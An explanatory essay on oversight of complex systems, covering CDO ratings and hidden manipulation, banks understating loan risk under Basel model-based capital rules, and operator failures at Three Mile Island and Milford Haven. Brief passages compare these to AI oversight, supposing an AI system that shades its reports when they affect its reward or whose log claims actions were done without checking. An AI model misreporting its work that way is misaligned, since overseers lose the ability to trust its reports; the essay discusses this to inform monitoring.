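Computer scientists call this last task the densest-subgraph problem, and they knew of no fast method for large cases. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 derivatives out of 100, and the number grows very quickly as the market grows. A buyer need not try every combination, but the paper assumes that no shortcut works well enough. It does not rely on worst-case hardness, as *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a computer scientist's post on the blog Healthy Algorithms, points out. This matters because many hardness results concern only the worst cases, so the problems they cover may often be easy in practice.

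The result shows that disclosure has a limit, because a buyer could see the contents of every derivative and still be unable to check whether the seller had arranged them fairly. A better model of default risk would not help, since the buyer's estimates are already right. The result does not show that any bank rigged its CDOs in this way. The same limit on disclosure could apply to other overseers, including those of AI systems, when the party they oversee knows more than they do and arranges the material they must check.

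### Complexity, fees or bad data

Data on subprime lending were poor. Subprime lending on a large scale was recent, and house prices had been rising, so past records gave little evidence of what would happen when prices fell. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a conference call in March 2007, in which Fitch said its models would break down completely if house prices fell by 1–2% for an extended period. Poor data can explain why so many AAA securities failed together, but they explain less well why complex deals did worse than simpler ones from the same year and underwriter.

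That difference is small compared with the overall failure rate. If the relationship is roughly linear, about 31% of AAA securities would have defaulted even in deals one standard deviation simpler than average. The kind of complexity Ghent and colleagues measured therefore explains only part of the failure. But their sample leaves out CDOs. In CDOs, the second layer magnified errors in the data, so bad data and complexity are better treated as parts of one explanation than as competing ones.

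Fees gave the agencies a reason not to examine the securities too closely. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products, more than it earned from its traditional business of rating corporate bonds. Former Moody's analysts blamed the poor ratings on the pursuit of market share. At one agency, an analyst who worried that the model missed half of a deal's risk wrote to a colleague that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, said the agency had not devoted nearly enough resources to getting its ratings right, which suggests that time and staff were also short.

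Sellers also pay for ratings of corporate bonds, but those ratings did not fail on anything like the same scale. Not everyone who profited from the mortgage deals knew they were bad. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS suffered some of the greatest losses because they had kept top-rated CDO tranches and, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, believed their own models. This is only partial evidence of honest error, because bankers earned bonuses on sales volume regardless of what later happened to their firms. An early version of Ghent and colleagues' study (2014) reported that agencies rated complex deals more leniently, which would link fees and complexity, but the summary of the published version does not include that finding.

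Commercial mortgage deals also became more complex. Robert A. Brown argues in a law journal article that this $800 billion market had neither widespread defaults nor evidence of fraud, so complexity alone cannot ruin a market. His argument is compatible with Furfine's finding that the more complex commercial deals did worse than the simpler ones. The most plausible reading is that bad loans and falling house prices started the losses, the layered structures magnified them, and fees weakened the agencies' incentive to check.

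Other overseers might have caught the agencies' errors. Insurers that guaranteed earlier mortgage securities had analysed the deals themselves, but newer structures did not use these insurers, and CDO managers became the main buyers of BBB tranches. Wing Chau, who ran two firms that managed CDOs, told the commission that he had relied on the ratings. Regulators also relied on them to set bank capital requirements. A deal could therefore pass several seemingly separate checks that all relied on one agency's estimate.

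### What later rules changed

Reformers tried to give sellers a stake in the quality of what they sold. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, US regulators required sellers of most securitisations to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, though they exempted pools of home loans that met certain lending standards. The European Union set the same minimum.

Experience before 2008 casts doubt on risk retention as a remedy. Issuers often kept the lowest tranche, which, according to Ghent and colleagues, gave them a reason to favour payment rules that hurt senior investors. Keeping an equal share of every tranche avoids this conflict, but US rules allow either arrangement. Retention also does not prevent honest mistakes, as the losses at Citigroup and Merrill Lynch showed.

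Since 2019 the EU has also had a label for "simple, transparent and standardised" securitisations. A labelled deal must contain loans of a similar type and no tranches of other deals, and its seller must give investors past default data and a model of how payments flow. Banks can hold less capital against labelled deals. The ban on including tranches of other deals removes the structure that magnified errors most in Coval and colleagues' simulation, and it works even if nobody estimates the correlation correctly. Ghent and colleagues conclude that standardisation could benefit investors, although they did not test such a rule.

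How agencies are paid changed less. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Dodd-Frank Act did little about sellers paying the agencies. A Senate panel that had spent two years on the causes of the crisis suggested that the US securities regulator rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Coval and colleagues proposed that agencies treat their estimates of default and correlation as uncertain, which would leave far fewer securities with a AAA rating.

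The effect of the reforms is hard to isolate because the market they were meant to repair had collapsed before any of them existed. Quarterly US sales of structured products peaked at about $100 billion around the start of 2007 and fell below $5 billion in early 2008. Fewer defaults since then could reflect more cautious lending or rising house prices as much as better oversight. A fairer test would compare labelled and unlabelled deals from the same year and seller, and follow both through a fall in house prices.

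## Bank capital rules and banks that measured their own risk

Banks know far more about their own loans than their supervisors do. From 2007, international rules let large banks estimate the risk of those loans themselves, and the estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Supervisors then had to judge the statistical models behind the estimates, which is much harder than checking a bank's sums against a fixed table.

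### Capital and risk weights

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators set a minimum and scale it by a risk weight, a percentage that should be higher for riskier assets:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies. It needs €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100%, but only €4 million at 50%. If €5 million of the loans prove worthless, a bank with €8 million of capital has €3 million left, while a bank with €4 million is insolvent. Yet banks often prefer the lower weight because it lets them lend more with the same capital, and because deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift part of any large loss onto others.

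### From 30 pages to 616

The Basel Committee, which brings together banking supervisors from many countries, agreed its first capital standard, Basel I, in 1988. It was 30 pages long and had five risk weights, from zero to 100%. Haldane and Madouros (2012), two Bank of England officials, recall in their speech *The dog and the frisbee* that a bank could work out its capital requirement with pen and paper. The weakness of Basel I was that it gave the same weight to assets of very different risk, so a bank could replace safe borrowers with risky ones, charge more interest and hold no extra capital.

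Regulators later tried to match capital more closely to risk. An amendment in 1996 let banks use their own models for trading risks. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let them do the same for loans and ran to 347 pages. Basel III, the response to the 2008 crisis, ran to 616. The number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its required capital rose from single figures to several million. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the loan book alone could require several thousand estimates of default and loss, typically based on 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one cycle of crises.

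Supervisors also received far more information. The returns British banks filed could have about 150 entries in 1974 and more than 7,500 by 2012. Staffing grew as well, from one regulator for every 11,000 people working in British finance in 1980 to one for every 300 in 2011. But Haldane and Madouros warn that rapid hiring can lower the average experience of supervisors, few of whom have worked through a full cycle.

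### What one more rule does to the person applying it

Page counts are a crude measure of complexity. Colliard and Georg (2022), in *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, treat a regulation as an algorithm that takes in a bank's balance sheet and follows a series of instructions to reach a regulatory action, such as a pass or a fail. They count the operations in the regulation and the distinct concepts those operations refer to, much as computer scientists measure software. For example, in the rule "claims on banks shall have a risk weight of 20%", "shall have" is an operation, and "claims", "banks" and "risk weight" are concepts.

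This approach distinguishes how many rules a problem needs, regardless of wording, from how hard a text is to understand and how long a procedure takes. For example, a rulebook that exempts small banks from most requirements could be hard to read and slow to apply to a large bank, but quick to apply to a small one.

To test their measures, Colliard and Georg wrote a program that generated random sets of rules in the style of Basel I, and they kept 38 that were reasonably plausible. Finance students at the business school HEC Paris then computed the risk-weighted assets of an imaginary bank by multiplying each asset by its risk weight and adding up the results. Each problem had a known answer. *Measuring Regulatory Complexity*, a later presentation (Georg and Colliard 2024), gives results for 118 students. Adding one rule to the average of 4.79 cut the chance of a correct answer from 68.6%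 to 53.8%. Adding one concept to the average of 16.66 raised the time needed for a correct answer from 132 to 145 seconds. Supervisors have more training than students and use software, but they face far more than five rules.

The version published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025 adds evidence from banks, which told the European Banking Authority which rules cost them most. According to HEC Paris' *Why Longer Regulations Aren’t Necessarily More Complex* (2026), the number of rules accounted for 89% of what drove the differences in cost, and length explained virtually nothing. Rewriting the rules in fewer pages would therefore save banks little. Large and medium-sized banks were more sensitive to the number of rules and small banks to the number of concepts, perhaps because small banks are exempt from many obligations but still have to learn what the rules mean. The student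 experiment is better evidence about mistakes, because the banks reported their own costs and a costly rule does not necessarily lead to bad decisions.

### A natural experiment in Germany

Basel II gave banks a choice. Under the standard approach, the risk weight for the unsecured part of a company loan was normally fixed at 100%. Under the model-based approach, the weight depended on the bank's own estimate of the chance that the borrower would default within a year. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45, mostly very large, applied to use models. Approval worked as follows:

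1. The bank divided its loans into portfolios, each with its own set of models, and gave supervisors a timetable of up to five years for moving them to the new approach.
2. Supervisors examined the models, which the bank must already have used internally for at least three years. They generally took applications in the order they arrived and held back models that lacked data or performed badly.
3. Once supervisors approved a model, its estimates set the capital for the whole portfolio. The bank could not move individual loans in or out.
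4. Until then, the fixed weights applied, but the bank still had to report its default estimates.

For several years, therefore, the same bank had some loans on which a low estimate saved capital and others on which it saved nothing.

A manufacturer might borrow from two banks, one with an approved risk model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default within a year, and the right answer is the same for both, because German loan contracts commonly treat a default on one loan as a default on all. Behn and colleagues compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that they were 22–29% lower where they determined the bank's capital requirement. Neither a recession nor a difference in borrowers can explain this gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between banks in each year.

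The approved models were better than the others at separating firms that later defaulted from those that did not. Supervisors therefore seem to have approved the better models first, which should have made the estimates that set capital more accurate. The order of approval could have distorted the result if banks had instead rushed their most flattering models through first.

For a typical loan, the effect on capital was moderate. At the median estimated chance of default, 0.38%, banks needed €5.19 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending. If the true chance was 0.49–0.54%, the requirement should have been €5.85–€6.09.

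### How much capital was missing

Behn and colleagues also compared the banks' estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012, because a gap between two banks' estimates shows that the incentive mattered but not which bank was right. They used about 297,000 yearly loan records from the 45 banks.

| | Estimate set capital | Estimate did not set capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
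| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49% | 59% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks reported too little risk where their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold, and they did so every year, during both the recession and the recovery. They reported slightly too much risk on average where the estimates did not affect that amount.

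To see how this affected capital, Behn and colleagues took the loans whose risk estimates determined capital requirements and split them into four equal groups. The table shows the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Estimated chance of default | Using the banks' estimates | Using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1–0.4% | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | €6.7 | €9.4 |
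| Above 1.1% | €13.5 | €14.3 |

If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. The group of loans that looked safest accounted for €24.4 billion of this. The banks' estimates of the chance of default in that group averaged 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted. Under the formula, risk weights rise steeply with the chance of default when that chance is very low, so understating a small risk saves a lot of capital.

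The 76% is a rough calculation, and it measures something broader than the 22–29% gap between banks. It includes honest errors as well as any response to incentives, and it covers five years that began with a financial crisis. Whatever its cause, the shortfall mattered because it left banks with less capital to absorb losses.

Models were also expensive to set up, so mainly large banks used them. After the reform, those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the benefits of this extra lending outweigh the risk of having less capital behind it.

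### Whether the banks knew

Interest rates suggest that the banks were aware of the risk. Behn and colleagues worked out the rates for a smaller sample from repayment patterns and firms' accounts. They found that banks charged more on loans where the bank's own risk estimate determined how much capital it had to hold, even when comparing loans to the same firm in the same year. A bank that believed its low estimate would have had little reason to charge extra.

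Banks also understated risk more when they had more to gain from it. Among banks lending to the same firm, those with less capital reported lower risk, as did those that relied more on lending for income. The understatement was larger for loans made in the year after the rules changed than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

Yet banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a firm's managers, and do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks could leave such doubts out of a new assessment without altering the approved model.

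A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk may win the loan. That estimate then enters the records, even if nobody at the bank has deliberately lowered the figures. This fits the finding that new loans were the worst affected, but it fits the interest rates less well, since a bank that underestimated the risk would be more likely to win business by charging less.

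Letting banks depart more freely from the models that supervisors had approved seems unlikely to have helped. Under an advanced version of the approach, which let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher.

### Why supervisors did not see it

Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Supervisors assessed these models one at a time, and a single model rarely covers enough defaults to reveal a moderate bias. Suppose a model covers 500 loans and puts the chance of default at 1% when it is really 1.35%, an understatement of about 26%. Supervisors would expect five defaults a year and see about seven. But if loans default independently, supervisors who challenged a model whenever they saw seven or more defaults would also challenge a correct model in about 24% of years.

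With 50,000 loans, the expected number of defaults would be 500 and the actual number 675, a gap that chance would almost never produce. Behn and colleagues could find the bias because they pooled many models, banks and years. Real defaults also cluster in recessions, which makes it even harder to tell whether a model is wrong or the year was unusually bad.

Supervisors also did not see the interest rates on individual loans, and they would have noticed a sudden fall in banks' risk estimates for existing loans more easily than a bias in the estimates for new ones. Behn and colleagues cannot rule out that banks had undue influence over their supervisors. The evidence fits either that explanation or honest oversight of something too complicated to judge.

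In 2017 the European Central Bank, which by then supervised many of these banks, began reviewing their internal models, with about 100 staff and more than 200 on-site examinations. Behn and colleagues doubt that adding staff would solve the problem, or that having supervisors write the models would. They argue that banks would adapt to the supervisors' models too, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

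Comparing different banks' estimates for the same firm avoids part of the difficulty because it doesn't require judging how any model works. An overseer of AI could similarly compare a system's reports on the same work when they affect its reward and when they do not. However, the German comparison depended on some estimates having no effect on capital, so it stopped being possible as the remaining portfolios moved to models.

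### The case for simple rules

Haldane and Madouros had already argued that regulators should stop answering complexity with more complexity. Their title refers to a dog that catches a frisbee without knowing physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. A complicated model fitted to a short history can reflect chance patterns that won't last, and it gives a bank many ways to adjust the result. A long rulebook may also lead supervisors to check many small risks and miss a fatal one. The same argument arises for markets where AI systems trade.

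In one simulation, Haldane and Madouros generated prices from a known process and tested which models best forecast how much the prices would vary. Because a model of exactly the right form still had to estimate its parameters from past prices, it needed more than 400 years of daily data to beat a much simpler model.

Haldane and Madouros also tested the rules on about 100 real banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The leverage ratio is a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no risk weights. Before the crisis, it was on average 1.2 percentage points lower at these 37 banks than at the survivors, a statistically significant difference. Risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly between the two groups.

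The result was reversed among some 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. Risk-weighted ratios predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. Haldane and Madouros suggest that risk weights may work better for simple banks because those banks may be easier to model. They also suggest that US banks may have turned to riskier assets because they already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which, unlike risk weights, does not account for how risky assets are.

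The second explanation is the main objection to blunt rules. At a required leverage ratio of 4%, €4 million of capital can support €100 million of government bonds or €100 million of loans to struggling companies. A bank short of capital has a reason to choose the loans, which pay more. The leverage ratio may have predicted failures among large banks partly because many of them were not yet managing their business to meet it. It could become a worse predictor once it is a binding target. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this risk and suggest giving the two ratios a more equal role, so that a bank cannot satisfy one by exploiting the weakness of the other.

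More recent evidence also favours a combination. Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026), in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*, used a language model to rank changes to bank rules in 21 countries between 1995 and 2025 by how strict and how complex they were. A standard measure of systemic risk, the danger that banks fail together, fell by about 22% in the two years after changes that were both strict and complex. It also fell after strict but simple changes, but that reduction faded within a year, perhaps because banks found ways around the rules. Complex rules that were not strict were associated with poor returns on bank shares.

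Ellis and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and governments do not tighten rules at random, so other events may explain part of the pattern. The finding also conflicts less with Haldane and Madouros than it appears to, because Ellis and colleagues count a rule as complex if it adds a layer to existing ones. By that definition, adding a plain leverage ratio to risk weights can count as added complexity. Their result is therefore better evidence against relying on a single simple rule than against adding a simple rule to existing ones.

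### Leverage ratios and output floors as backstops

Basel III used the leverage ratio as a backstop, a limit that applies whether or not supervisors have noticed a fault in a bank's models. It set the minimum at 3%, which allows a bank to hold assets of up to 33 times its capital. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. A threshold of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms.

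In 2017, the Basel Committee added an output floor, which limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. In the German group that looked safest, the banks' estimates required €1.9 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending, compared with €8 under the standard approach. A bank with only such loans would have needed at least €5.8 under the floor, close to the €6.1 that actual defaults implied.

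For the riskiest group, the estimates already required €13.5, so the floor would have changed nothing. Because the floor applies to a bank's total, high weights on some loans can offset weights that are too low on others.

Both backstops also penalise banks whose assets really are safe. If the leverage ratio is the limit that binds, a bank needs as much capital to hold a government bond as to make a risky loan, so it may hold fewer bonds.

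### Where the rules stand in late 2026

US regulators used this argument when they relaxed the leverage requirement for the largest banks in a final rule released on 25 November 2025. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Certain Regulatory Capital Standards* (2025) says the change is meant to reduce disincentives to low-risk activities such as trading US government debt. The leverage ratio remains, but as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments* (2025), each parent company's extra leverage buffer is now half of a surcharge that reflects its importance to the financial system. Markets Media reports that the rule caps the buffer for bank subsidiaries at 1%.

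The rule took effect on 1 April 2026. Orrick (2025) reports that regulators expected it to lower parent companies' capital requirements by less than 2%, with larger reductions at their subsidiaries. Two Federal Reserve governors, Michael Barr and Lisa Cook, opposed it because they feared it would weaken protection against bank failures.

US regulators have also turned away from the output floor. Their March 2026 proposal for the remaining Basel III rules leaves out the floor for banks' trading businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026). *US blows the floors off Basel III* notes that US regulators had fought hard to include output floors in the international agreement. The rules were not yet final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote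 by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

The EU made a 3% leverage ratio binding in 2021 and has been phasing in the output floor since January 2025. Ellis and colleagues note that the floor and revised risk weights raise requirements for many large EU banks, even as the EU tries to simplify its rulebook. The US proposal has led to calls for the EU to relax its trading rules too.

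The UK has had a leverage requirement for its largest banks since 2016, but its output floor is not yet in force. JD Supra reports that the UK delayed the remaining Basel rules by a year, to January 2027, to wait for more clarity about American plans. The UK regulator published the final rules in January 2026, and KPMG says the floor's phase-in will end on 1 January 2030.

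## Operators at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

A bank supervisor can spend months examining a model, but the operators of a reactor or a refinery may have only minutes to work out what has gone wrong, and the plant keeps changing while they think. They have to infer much of its condition from gauges, lights and alarms.

### The first hours at Three Mile Island

In Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, pumps pushed water through the hot reactor core to steam generators, where it heated a separate water supply called feedwater. High pressure kept the core's water from boiling. A tank on the same circuit, the pressuriser, held steam above water and regulated the pressure. A relief valve at its top opened if the pressure rose too high.

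The feedwater pumps at Three Mile Island stopped just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny reconstructed what followed in its report, *The Need for Change* (1979).

| Time after the first pump stopped | What the plant did | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pressure rose and the relief valve opened | |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shut down automatically, though radioactive decay still produced heat | |
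| 13 seconds | Pressure fell far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open | Saw a panel light go out and took the valve to be shut |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps ran, but closed valves blocked the water | Saw that the pumps were running and missed the lights for the closed valves |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection pumps started automatically and sent about 1,000 gallons a minute towards the core | |
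| About 4½ minutes | Pressure kept falling while the pressuriser filled up | Stopped one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 8 minutes | Feedwater reached the steam generators | Found the closed valves and opened them |
| 73 and 100 minutes | The main coolant pumps shook badly because steam had mixed with the water | Stopped two of the pumps, then the other two |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stopped | Closed a backup valve behind the relief valve |

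The panel light misled the crew because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. It was lit while power was holding the valve open and went out when the power was cut, whether or not the valve closed. An AI agent's log can mislead an overseer in the same way if it marks a file as deleted when the agent issues the command, without a check that the file is gone.

Other readings pointed to a leak. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to a high temperature there. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel, out of the operators' sight. After 11 minutes an alarm signalled water in the sump of the reactor building.

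The crew cut the cooling water because they wrongly concluded that the circuit held too much. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, since without a cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. A rising level in the pressuriser normally meant too much water in the circuit. But with the valve at the top open, water surged up into the pressuriser while steam bubbles formed elsewhere and took up the space. The level rose as the circuit emptied, and no gauge showed how much water was left around the core.

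More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and nothing suppressed the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded them fell more than two and a half hours behind. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

About half the core melted, though the reactor building contained most of the radioactive material. The commission concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident if the crew had left the injection pumps on. It also concluded that the crew should have recognized they were losing coolant because the pressure was falling while the temperature held steady.

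That inference was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also cut the injection too soon. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew found the valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the instructions had not reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident. When two crews make the same mistake, their training and displays are a more likely cause than individual incompetence.

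### Procedures that start from symptoms

Before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers drew up a list of single faults for a plant's safety report and wrote a procedure for each. The crew had to decide which fault on the list would explain the readings before it could choose a procedure. The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) describes this approach.

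At Three Mile Island, the feedwater pumps stopped, closed valves blocked the emergency supply and the relief valve stuck, all at once. Writing a procedure for every combination of faults is impractical, because a plant that can suffer 30 separate faults has 435 possible pairs and 4,060 possible sets of three. Lochbaum (2016) adds in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that even a correct diagnosis did not help much when the equipment named in the procedure was broken.

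Symptom-based procedures base the crew's actions on what it can measure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed an early rule of this kind in April 1979. It required operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors to leave emergency injection on until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless another set of pumps was reliably supplying enough water.

Water's boiling point depends on pressure. At the normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 647°F, so coolant at 582°F has a margin of 65°F. If pressure falls to 1,350 pounds per square inch, the boiling point drops to about 582°F, leaving no margin. A crew following the rule would keep the pumps running even if it didn't know whether a valve had stuck or a pipe had broken.

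The IAEA distinguishes three versions of the approach. In the simplest, each reading outside its safe range leads directly to an action. The second groups the readings by the safety function they relate to, such as removing heat. The third combines all the readings to work out the state of the whole plant, and prescribes actions for that state regardless of how the plant reached it.

Many plants with reactors by the American manufacturer Westinghouse use the second version. Their crews monitor six functions, in this order of priority:

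1. The chain reaction has stopped.
2. Enough coolant is reaching the core.
3. The heat has somewhere to go.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is intact.
6. The circuit holds the right amount of water.

If one of these functions is in serious danger, the crew leaves whatever procedure it was following and works to restore that function. The IAEA advises designers to choose functions specific enough that their status is unambiguous, and separate enough that restoring one has little effect on the others. The first condition deals with uncertainty about the fault and the second with interactions between the plant's parts.

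These procedures can be cruder than the right procedure for a known fault. The IAEA says the action "need not be an optimum response", so long as it protects the function until the crew understands more. Many utilities therefore kept their old procedures and added the new ones. In one country, operators followed the procedure for the fault they had diagnosed while a technical adviser watched the overall state of the plant. If the state crossed set limits, the adviser ordered them to switch to the new procedures.

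The adviser's check is useful because it does not depend on the crew's diagnosis, whereas several of the checks on mortgage securities relied on the same rating. The arrangement can still fail if the two sets of procedures call for contradictory actions, and the IAEA warns that plants must resolve such conflicts in advance.

### How the new procedures have held up

Accidents are too rare to show how much the new procedures reduced risk, so much of the evidence comes from crews in simulators. Plants also improved training and instruments after 1979. US regulators, for example, required a direct indication of whether a relief valve was open. All of these changes could have contributed to any improvement in the safety record.

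Rewriting the procedures was difficult. According to the NRC's *Task HF4*, the regulator told plants in 1982 to submit packages describing how they would upgrade their procedures, and began auditing the results in 1984. In 1986 it notified the industry of deficiencies in the upgrades.

A loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985 severely tested the procedures. According to NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the plant lost part of its feedwater at 90% power and the rest after the reactor shut down. An operator had tried to start the emergency supply before the automatic system did, but pressed the wrong buttons and cut off both steam generators. Equipment faults then kept the crew from quickly undoing the mistake. NRC's *Issue 125* reports that the generators boiled dry and the relief valve opened three times, failing to close promptly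 the third time. An operator shut the backup valve as a precaution, which the crew at Three Mile Island had taken more than two hours to do.

With no feedwater, a crew can still cool the core by "feed and bleed", which means pumping water into the reactor circuit and letting it out through the relief valve. The procedures at Davis-Besse called for this, but the supervisor held off, expecting feedwater to return soon. Feedwater returned after operators left the control room to work on the equipment by hand, and the core was undamaged.

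Delay is understandable, because feed and bleed deliberately spills radioactive water inside the reactor building and can put a plant out of service for a long time. Trainees who study NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater Event* (2008), a training manual chapter, are expected to be able to explain why a supervisor might be reluctant to use it. A procedure can spare a crew from diagnosing the fault, but someone still has to accept the consequences of the remedy. If the attempt to restore feedwater had failed, the delay would have left the crew less time to cool the core.

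Symptom-based procedures also need accurate readings. In March 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi, in Japan, cut power to the instruments in the control room for units 1 and 2. When operators restored a water gauge at unit 1, it showed water above the fuel, although the fuel was already uncovered. The IAEA had concluded in 1985 that the new procedures should enable operators to face any kind of event, but the procedures assumed readings and power that the operators at Fukushima did not have.

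### Protection that does not wait for the crew

Automatic protection means that operators don't have to act in the first minutes of an accident. Sensors measure pressure, temperature and other quantities, and the system shuts down the reactor or starts emergency pumps when a reading passes a set limit. The crew's first job is to check that this has happened. Some countries specify how long a plant must be safe without operator action after an accident begins. German standards, for example, require 30 minutes.

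A false shutdown is expensive, so designers often use four sensors and have the system shut down when any two signal danger. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false shutdown is about 0.06% and the chance of missing real danger is about 0.0004%. Voting works well here because each sensor is reliable. A majority vote would not help reviewers who each miss most flaws. A fault that affects all four sensors, such as bad calibration, would undo most of the benefit.

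At Three Mile Island the automatic protection largely worked. It shut down the reactor in eight seconds and started the injection pumps in two minutes, and then the crew overrode it. Forbidding such overrides would keep operators from stopping a system that has started by mistake or is doing harm, which they sometimes need to do. The 50°F rule is a compromise that lets operators turn off the pumps only when a measurement shows that doing so is safe.

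Automatic protection also covers only the dangers its designers foresaw and paid to guard against. Refineries have usually relied more on their operators, who must decide during an upset whether to keep a unit running.

### Five hours at Milford Haven

On Sunday 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The explosion came about five hours later, at 1:23 p.m. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its investigation in 1997 and traced the following sequence:

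1. A valve that let liquid out of a distillation column closed during the disturbance and stayed shut. The control system showed it as open.
2. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave, so the pressure rose. Relief valves sent the excess to the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas.
3. The operators tried to drain liquid from other parts of the unit and keep it running, which sent still more liquid towards the flare.
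4. The flare drum, a vessel that separates liquid from gas before the gas is burned, overfilled. An earlier modification had removed its fast automatic pump-out.
5. Liquid entered a corroded outlet pipe meant for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire.

The Milford Haven accident injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and caused about £48 million in damage. As at Three Mile Island, a display that showed the wrong position for a valve misled the operators. The Milford Haven operators had hours rather than minutes to find the fault, but the extra time did not help.

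In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly and done nothing else, each would have had 4.8 seconds per alarm. The priorities gave little guidance because 87% of the unit's alarms were set as high priority. The operators missed the alarm most directly related to the explosion, which was for the high level in the flare drum.

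They also missed that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary of the case, notes that the control screens did not give the necessary overview of the process. The operators could look up individual readings, but had to combine them in their heads while the alarms kept coming. The summary also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An early shutdown would have been the refinery's equivalent of a symptom-based response, because it would not have required anyone to find the stuck valve.

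HSE recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making the safety-critical ones easy to tell apart. It also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

### How many alarms a person can handle

Two guides express this advice in numbers. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, first published Publication 191 in 1999, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The US-based International Society of Automation published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009 and revised it in 2016.

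Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives the ISA-18.2 limits for normal running in its article *Make some alarming moves*. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' guide *Lead process safety metrics*, which draws on both documents, defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

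Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists typical targets for alarm priorities of about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high. It also lists a target of less than 1% of the time in alarm flood, or about 14 minutes a day, and lists over 5% as the level that requires action.

To meet the limits, a plant reviews its alarms one at a time. Under the IChemE definition, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act, so engineers can remove any alarm that needs no response. They can also repair sensors that keep switching on and off, and set the system to suppress alarms that follow automatically from another event, such as the low-flow alarms that sound when someone stops a pump on purpose.

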